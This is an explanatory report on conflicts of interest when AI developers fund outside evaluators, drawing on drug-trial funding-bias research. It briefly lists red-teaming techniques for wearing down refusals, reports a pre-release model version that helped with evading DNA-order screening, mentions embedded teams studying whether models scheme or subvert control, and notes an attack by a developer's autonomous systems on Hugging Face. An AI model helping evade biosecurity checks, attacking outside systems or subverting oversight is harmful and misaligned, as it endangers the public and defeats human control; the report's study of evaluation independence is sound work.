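# Conflicts of interest when AI developers pay outside firms to test their models

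## What is a conflict of interest in paid AI testing?

Companies that build AI models, called developers, often have outside organisations test a new model before its release. These outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the protections meant to stop users from exploiting those abilities. The developer arranges the test, decides how much access to give, and in many cases pays. It may then include the findings in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its safety tests.

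A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as income, could sway a judgement that should serve another purpose. An evaluator paid by the company whose product it judges has a conflict of interest. So does a physician who runs a drug trial for the drug's manufacturer. Medical researchers have studied that case for decades because drug companies pay for most trials of their own drugs.

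Outside testing is a response to a simpler conflict of interest, which arises when AI companies test their own models. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, also name conflicts of interest as a key difficulty when companies assess their own models. Hiring an outside firm ends the self-grading, but the firm may still have a conflict of interest because the company it is assessing pays it.

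### One test before one release

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that tests how useful AI models are for biological misuse, access to its model GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio worked with several versions of the same underlying model. Some had the full protections intended for the public, one had its separate filters for biological content switched off, and another had no biological safeguards. SecureBio chose the methods, and OpenAI offered suggestions on elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, multiple attempts and extra training.

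With the filters off, the model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. More importantly, it refused only 2.1 per cent of SecureBio's requests for help in getting dangerous DNA orders past commercial suppliers' checks. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request with the filters off. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. The versions with full protections had refused throughout, so the fault was in a second layer of defence, which matters when someone gets past the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

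OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. The card's biology pages, quoted at length in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), present OpenAI's internal tests alongside a laboratory-automation test credited to Sequitur Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections for evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the safety lab Apollo Research. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it regularly publishes summaries of outside assessments, for example in system cards, and that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, which some decline. SecureBio asks developers for funding in some engagements and accepts none in others. A commissioned evaluation is a test that the developer both arranges and pays for, in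 money, computing credits or both.

In the GPT-6.2 episode, the evaluator found a fault, OpenAI corrected it, and SecureBio published the figures from before and after the correction. Nothing in the episode looks like bias. But OpenAI decided when access began, what the evaluator could use and when the model would ship, and a less cooperative developer could have made those decisions differently.

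### What outside evaluators do

A capability test measures what a model can do. Some are sets of questions, such as SecureBio's virology test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. Others give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as reproducing a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test GPT-5 on long stretches of autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The teams used their own methods.

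Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or to get past its protections. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include AI developers, lists typical techniques: prompts written to defeat safety training, long conversations that gradually wear down a refusal, and requests reworded until the model's protections miss them.

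In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiment and outsiders examine its methods. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Its staff trained the model further, as an attacker might, to estimate the worst it could do. Outside reviewers then spent several weeks on the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. It chose review over independent testing because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such work. However, reviewers see only designs and results, and as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, they cannot catch mistakes that show up only when someone runs the test.

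Expert probing is looser, with specialists trying the model on problems from their own field and answering a structured survey. Before GPT-5's release, biologists worked through their own scenarios with a version that OpenAI had trained to answer even harmful requests. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice.

A one-line summary saying that outside experts tested the model can hide these differences. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week with two early versions of GPT-5.5, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning them by hand. They found the refusals fairly robust, though a harmless-sounding framing sometimes weakened them. SecureBio wrote that it was unsure whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards, because it had not systematically tried to break them. The work combined expert probing with capability tests, and a reader who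 mistook it for thorough red teaming would be more reassured than SecureBio was.

Developers use the results to make decisions about release. The Forum describes a two-stage process. The developer first asks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Findings from outside firms can inform either stage. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had judged to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that this required stronger safeguards during development and before release. A developer therefore faces more work, and possibly a later launch, when a capability score is high or a refusal rate is low.

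The developer also benefits from an honest test, since a fault does less damage if testers find it before attackers do. Developers want to learn about faults early and in private, but they also want the public results to be favorable.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard account in medicine goes back to Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Thompson defines a conflict of interest as conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary interest might be financial gain.

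In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, adjusted the wording. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of such undue influence. Replacing "tends to" with "risk" is a small but useful change, because a reader could take "tends to" to mean that judgement is usually swayed, not just that it might be.

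An outside evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Its secondary interests include the fee, the next contract, and the prestige of working with a famous company. Most of these are legitimate, since evaluators have salaries to pay. The committee considered a secondary interest objectionable only when it outweighs the primary one in a professional decision. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, though the committee did not think it more corrupting.

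One of the committee's reasons for that focus applies less well to AI. The committee argued that companies exert influence mainly through financial ties because they have no scientific prizes to award. But an AI developer can also offer access to a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, and an evaluator that turns down every payment still depends on the developer for that access.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not it has influenced anyone. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* closes by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and looking forward to further engagement with AI companies. This is ordinary courtesy, but it also states a secondary interest. Despite that interest, the report includes the unflattering finding that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

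Bias does not require dishonesty either. The committee cited research suggesting that even small gifts can affect decisions and that people may not notice the effect. In a trial, bias can enter through the lead investigator's many choices: which patients qualify, whether a side effect came from the drug, which statistical analysis to run. Model testing involves many similar choices. In one GPT-5.5 exercise, SecureBio found that the model refused, wholly or in part, 23 per cent of requests for help in evading DNA screening, yet typically went on to submit a partly correct answer. The tester has to decide whether such attempts count as refusals and how to score them. Scoring refusals as zero makes the model look less capable, while leaving them out means the score covers only the attempts the model did not refuse. SecureBio reported results both ways. An evaluator anxious to keep a client could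 bias the results without falsifying anything, by settling a few dozen such questions in the same direction, each time for a defensible reason.

The National Academies committee considered and rejected an argument that professionals with a conflict often make, that people should judge their work and ignore their income. Motives are usually impossible to establish, and a proper attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the harm is done. In AI testing, outsiders may also lack access to the model that was tested. For example, they cannot repeat SecureBio's work on the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, because OpenAI never released that version.

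Paid tests can warrant different degrees of suspicion. The committee judged the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. AI testing leaves evaluators a lot of discretion. The committee observed that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, but in August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that capability evaluations had no technical standards and that accreditation of assessors was at an early stage. The relationships can also be close. For example, SecureBio assessed four OpenAI models between April and November 2026. The size of the secondary interest depends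 on how much of an evaluator's budget comes from developers, which varies between organisations.

Some hard choices in this field involve a conflict between two primary interests, which the committee calls a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest. For example, SecureBio withholds details that could help an attacker, which sets the public's interest in knowing against its interest in safety. Withholding a result because it would embarrass a client would instead reflect a conflict of interest, but readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which reason applied.

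### The vocabulary of drug trials

The conflict of interest described so far is the evaluator's. The developer is an interested party, and nobody expects it to be neutral about its own product. It can also skew a result without influencing the evaluator's judgement, for instance by allowing too little time for testing or supplying an unrepresentative version of the model. Medical researchers use the term "funding bias" for a systematic tendency of results or conclusions to favour whoever paid for the study, however the influence occurred. Their terms for the parts of a trial help to identify how it occurred.

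| Term in drug trials | Meaning | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The company or body that starts and pays for a trial | The developer |
| Contract research organisation | A firm that a sponsor hires to run a trial | An outside evaluator carrying out a commissioned evaluation |
| Protocol | The written plan, fixing what the trial tests, how, and how researchers will analyse the results | The test plan: model versions, tasks, elicitation and scoring rules |
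| Endpoint | The outcome that decides how well the drug did, such as deaths | A score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses |
| Comparator | What researchers compare the drug with, such as a rival drug | An earlier model, a rival's model or human experts |
| Registry | A public database that lists trials before they start, so that outsiders can notice missing results | Would be a public list of planned model tests |

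The comparison with drug trials is imperfect. A contract research organisation generally works to a protocol that the sponsor has approved, whereas SecureBio insists on choosing its own methods. A manufacturer also cannot alter a drug's molecule halfway through a trial and carry on, but OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that failed to refuse, about a week or less after hearing of the failure. Being able to make such corrections is an advantage of testing before release, but it also means that a published score may describe a model the developer has already corrected in response to the same test, so readers need to know which version was tested.

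How much AI testing can learn from medicine depends on two questions. The first is which of the ways sponsors shape drug trials are also open to AI developers. A mechanism carries over only if the developer controls the same decision as the sponsor and has a similar reason to use it. The second is which structural safeguards, meaning rules about who pays for, chooses, plans or publishes a test, have measurably changed results where someone has tried them. Candidates include preregistration (recording a study's plan, with a date, before the results are known), public registries, disclosure of payments, rules on independence, and payment through a third party.

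## Who pays the outside testers now, and how?

Outside organisations run a minority of the safety tests that developers cite when they release a model. A 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, covered every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. It traced each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 mapped evaluations themselves, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per system card.

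The same small group of evaluators appears in different developers' model cards, and some of them receive money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate. A few philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recur across the map. Some overlap would appear in a field this small even if funders picked recipients at random, but the researchers found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce. The comparison doesn't establish the cause, which may simply be a shortage of funders who understand the subject.

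The method depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, as the researchers acknowledge, so an undisclosed fee looks the same as no fee. The researchers worked from system cards, so they could not count tests that developers left out. Omitting outside tests that a developer commissioned makes the 68 per cent figure too high, and omitting internal tests makes it too low. The figure also gives every test equal weight, so a question set that takes an afternoon counts as much as a month of attempts to break a model's safeguards.

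"Funded by the developer" can also mean that the tester received a cash fee, free use of a model, or a gift from one of the developer's employees.

### Fees, free use and donations

In November 2025, OpenAI said that it compensates outside assessors through direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both, and that payment never depends on the results of an assessment. That rule excludes a bonus for a clean report, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

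The amounts are harder to find. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, and one lists the agreement's own terms and conditions as confidential information. An assessor bound by that wording would need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ, but clauses like these would help explain why an account based on disclosures has gaps.

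METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, accepts no compensation for its model evaluations or its assessments of developers' risks. It relies on donations. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough that it does not need any one developer's fee.

METR does accept help in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure how much a customer uses a model. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the developers are subsidising some of its general work as well as the tests of their own products. How much this matters depends on what the tokens would have cost and whether METR could easily have afforded them.

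METR also relies on developers' cooperation for most of its model evaluations. Its published list has 15 reports dated between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR made 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, made with no company involvement, cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test.

Some of METR's ties to AI companies do not involve payment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That limit on authority would apply to any evaluator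 that works by invitation, paid or unpaid. The social ties are more particular to METR, and refusing fees does not remove them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, gets much of its income from people who work for developers. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, which Transluce can spend as it sees fit. It received nothing that year from the developers themselves.

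It is unclear how much that 38 per cent should worry a reader. An employee's gift is not the employer's, and employees may donate because they want someone to scrutinise their company. But donors may also own shares in their employer, and a damaging report could reduce the value of those shares. The figure may also understate how much of the money originated at the two companies. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the figure would exclude a gift from someone who had left the month before with a large shareholding.

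Transluce's policy allows it to sell evaluations to AI developers and accept computing credits from them, provided that it discloses both. It requires developers to disclose paid evaluations too. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, on 3 November 2026. The policy bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest, and Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers.

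By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, aims to charge its partners at least what industry consultants would charge, and it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that cheap work would subsidise the partner. By that logic, an evaluator that tests a rich company's model for free is giving the company a gift paid for by donors. Epoch AI's partnerships extend well beyond model testing (one dealt with AI's energy demand), and it promises to disclose any industry sponsorship.

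Philanthropists can also pay for tests that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, describes a $200,000 grant to the research organisation Apart Research for a six-month task force. The task force is testing models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Another grant pays for related evaluations by the safety organisation FAR.AI. The evaluators must give their results to a public authority, and the money does not come from the model's developer.

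### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest agreement so far, by value, is between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Its staff are to evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

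Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says that such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which an outsider with a week's access to a finished model cannot do.

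Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) combines the two sums. The $2 billion is an expected investment in capacity, so it does not show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

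Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying because neither existed yet. Anthropic also wrote that no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

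Accenture was already doing a lot of business with Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group built around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture also sells help with adopting Claude and launched a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, with Anthropic.

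Accenture thus buys the models it will test, and it earns money by persuading other companies to use them. A report that Claude was unsafe for business use could cost Accenture consulting work worth more than the evaluation fee. This secondary interest would remain even if a government paid for the tests.

However, Accenture has a commercial reason to find faults early, because clients would blame it if it installed a system that then failed badly. Its AI business also doesn't depend on one supplier. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) points out that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal. And Accenture is large enough to carry on if it lost this contract, which may not be true of a small evaluator that depends on developers' fees. Even so, the conflict is serious by the National Academies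 committee's criteria, because the relationship is close, the commercial interest is large, and the lack of reporting standards gives the evaluators wide discretion.

Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need, explaining that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet this standard. One can argue that a firm of its size has ties to Anthropic without depending on it, but that is a fine distinction when thousands of its staff work with Anthropic's products.

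### The embedded programmes of autumn 2026

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. The idea came from an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published earlier in September. He committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September, after details emerged about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

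For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and lets them use internal tools, but METR takes no fee.

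METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published under this arrangement on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

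OpenAI's programme is narrower and varies more between evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each receives the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different points in training.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's terms give the team selected unreleased models, records of changes made during training, and computing power for its own tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the pilot builds on joint work with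 OpenAI, including research that stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience should help the team know where to look, but it also means Apollo Research will be judging work close to research it did with OpenAI.

METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it can sample from the model at different stages and read OpenAI's monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a further test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

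*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff were due to begin six weeks at OpenAI in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

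Goodfire will instead use its own software platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few evaluators have examined a company that had considered buying them. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should carry less weight as an outside check than METR's or Transluce's because its main purpose is to help the company it is examining.

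Critics have said more about access than about money. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In Von Arx's reading, only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

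METR and Transluce accept no fee at OpenAI, which makes their judgement easier to trust but does not widen what they can examine.

The terms may soon change, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. It would involve broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. In late November Mowshowitz still thought OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's September promise, but hoped it would be a step towards keeping that promise.

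The table sets out the main arrangements as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Evaluator | Source of money | Non-cash support from developers | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (at Anthropic) | Anthropic pays directly; Accenture also expects to invest its own money | Access comparable to an employee's | Largest user of Claude Code; sells Claude-based services; partnership with OpenAI |
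| METR (at Anthropic and OpenAI) | Donations; no fees from developers for evaluations | Model access and free tokens; equipment and workspace at Anthropic | Some staff have social ties to AI company employees; shared research centre |
| Transluce (at OpenAI) | No fee for the pilot; 38 per cent of 2025 revenue came from OpenAI and Anthropic employees | Computing power, devices and workspace | OpenAI approves the embedded staff |
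| Apollo Research (at OpenAI) | Unconfirmed for the pilot; OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors pay | Model access, tools and computing power | Earlier joint research with OpenAI |
| Goodfire (at OpenAI) | Unconfirmed for the pilot; OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors pay | Access to the internals of models | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| SecureBio (for OpenAI and Anthropic) | Asks developers for funding in some engagements, accepts none in others | Access to models before release | Four assessments of OpenAI models between April and November 2026 |
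| Epoch AI | Charges partners at least consultants' rates | Any data access agreements, which it undertakes to disclose | Holds some AI and semiconductor shares |

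## How much does sponsor funding change the results of drug trials?

Thousands of published drug trials name their funders, so researchers can compare results by who paid. The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

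Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as non-industry studies to have results that favoured the sponsor's product. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this risk ratio, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is 1.17 to 1.37. For example, if 50 out of 100 non-industry trials favoured the drug, about 64 out of 100 industry trials would, with an interval of about 59 to 69. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to have conclusions that favoured the product (1.19 to 1.51), or 67 trials out of 100 in the same example. The absolute difference is smaller if fewer non-industry trials favour the drug. If only 20 out of 100 did, a ratio of 1.27 would add about five.

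Lundh's team rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was so wide that industry trials might report favourable safety results anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other trials. This weakens the comparison with AI, because paid model tests mostly look for dangers rather than benefits.

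The conclusions of industry trials also agreed with their results less often (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) describes Merck's trial of its painkiller Vioxx against an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but five times the risk of a heart attack. The published paper gave the heart attack figure but suggested that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of the risk to the heart, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. An AI developer could likewise give a reassuring interpretation of an evaluator's accurate figures in a system card.

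Lundh's team found no difference between industry and other trials on most of the checks Cochrane's reviewers routinely make for known weaknesses. The checks covered how researchers randomised patients, whether staff could predict which treatment the next patient would get, how many patients the researchers lost track of, and whether they reported only some of their outcomes. Industry trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment (1.25, 1.05 to 1.50).

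Industry trials favoured the sponsor more often even though they passed the usual checks at least as well. Those checks mostly assess whether researchers carried out a given comparison properly. They don't cover whether the sponsor compared its drug with a weak competitor, and they can't reveal a trial that nobody published. The check for selective reporting addresses part of the problem, but Sterne considers it unreliable and notes that many reviewers mark it "unclear". A review of AI tests that checked only whether the evaluator ran its tasks correctly would miss the same problems.

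### Other estimates

Paul Ridker and Jose Torres (2006) found a similar gap in heart medicine. They examined 324 trials published in three leading medical journals between January 2000 and July 2005. According to HealthDay's *For-Profit Funding May Bias Clinical Trials*, the newer treatment came out ahead in 49 per cent of the 104 trials with only non-profit funding and in 67.2 per cent of the 137 with only for-profit funding, a risk ratio of about 1.37. California Healthline's *Industry-Backed Studies Yield More Favorable Results* puts the figure for trials with both kinds of funding in between, at 57 per cent. That is the order one would expect if a company's influence grew with its share of the funding, though jointly funded trials may also differ in other ways.

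A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, includes 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with other funders as well. The first rate is only 1.15 times the second (the risk ratio), but the paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9 from the same numbers. Odds are favourable trials divided by unfavourable ones, so they rise steeply as the success rate nears 100 per cent, and an odds ratio can make a difference look much larger than it is. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both rates are likely to be higher than the average for all trials.

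*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) examined how much better a drug looks in sponsored trials, which a count of favourable trials does not show. It used 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses, which combine the results of trials on the same question. Commercially funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by 5 per cent on average, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 15 per cent exaggeration to a 6 per cent understatement, so the data are compatible with no difference.

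The researchers had also planned to separate studies that looked only at who paid from those that looked at whether the funder was likely to have influenced a trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting. The first group found no significant exaggeration. The second found an average exaggeration of 12 per cent (3 to 21 per cent) where the risk of influence was high. Nejstgaard's team said the results needed confirmation, partly because they differed from those of earlier research.

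Some of the disagreement with Lundh's review may come from the method. Comparing trials within a meta-analysis helps ensure that they address the same question, but it can also hide some of the sponsor's influence. These trials tend to use similar comparators, so the method can miss the effect of a sponsor's choice of comparator. It can also miss trials that a sponsor left unpublished.

A larger project called COMFIT, with many of the same researchers, has data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) gives a preliminary estimate, based on about a fifth of those trials, that commercially funded trials exaggerate effects by 10 per cent (4 to 16 per cent). About 35 per cent of the trials in the database did not report who funded them. Reported sources can also be unreliable. *SPIRIT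 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review of five studies that compared protocols or registry entries with the published papers. The stated funding sources differed in a median of 45 per cent of cases. Such errors would usually make industry and non-industry trials look more alike than they are.

The size of the gap also depends on the field. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* found that, in trials from 2013 to 2015, treatments did better under for-profit than non-profit funding in cancer, infectious disease and neurology, but there was no clear difference in diabetes or heart disease. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of effects in cardiovascular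 trials, but only 12 per cent of its trials lacked industry money, so the comparison group was small. The gap that Ridker and Torres found may have narrowed since 2005. Funding may also have more effect on how often a heart treatment comes out ahead than on the size of its advantage.

### Do companies back winners or run better trials?

Company-funded trials could succeed more often than others without any bias, because companies may test better drugs. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average (Oostrom 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*), so a company has good reason to drop a drug that it expects to fail. Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and academics do, but that they also choose weaker drugs for comparison. A simple count such as Ridker and Torres's can't separate the effects of these two choices from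 any other effect of sponsorship.

Oostrom compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39 per cent. Companies choosing to test more effective drugs cannot explain these differences, because the same drugs were compared under different funders.

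Luck could still explain part of the effect. A drug that did unusually well in its maker's early trials might win approval and then look worse when others tested it. When Oostrom used only trials from after approval, the effect shrank by 15 per cent.

In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007), Lisa Bero and colleagues studied head-to-head trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. After adjusting for other features of the trials, they found that among industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a statistically significant result favoring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its own maker paid. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

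The evidence also counts against another innocent explanation, that companies can afford better trials, which detect real benefits that weaker trials miss. Industry trials do have better blinding, but that ought to lower the sponsor's success rate, since adequately blinded trials in the statin study were less likely to favour the test drug. Oostrom found that, for a given pair of drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in number of patients, length, dose and how ill the patients were at the start. Adjusting for these and other recorded features barely changed the estimate.

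Oostrom's comparison of companies with each other is harder to reconcile with this explanation. When only the company funding the trial varied, the sponsored drug appeared 83 per cent more effective, against 39 per cent when industry-funded trials were compared with unsponsored ones. Rival drug companies can all presumably afford good research, so if quality were the cause, the results should not favour whichever company paid.

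These tests don't rule out a role for trial design. The recorded design features accounted for about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect, but the interval extended to 45 per cent, and the data omitted factors such as how closely staff monitored patients. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to sponsors' selective publication of favourable trials. The evidence comes mainly from antidepressant trials, and the antipsychotic trials alone showed no statistically significant effect. The average trial in the sample dates from 2001, so the estimate partly reflects older practice.

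### Should funding itself count as a source of bias?

Cochrane's standard checklist for trials, the risk of bias tool, has no item for funding source. In 2013 Cochrane published editorials for and against adding one. Bero, a co-author of Lundh's review, argued that funding source fits the definition of bias and that there is empirical evidence of its effect. Bero said opponents assumed that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly.

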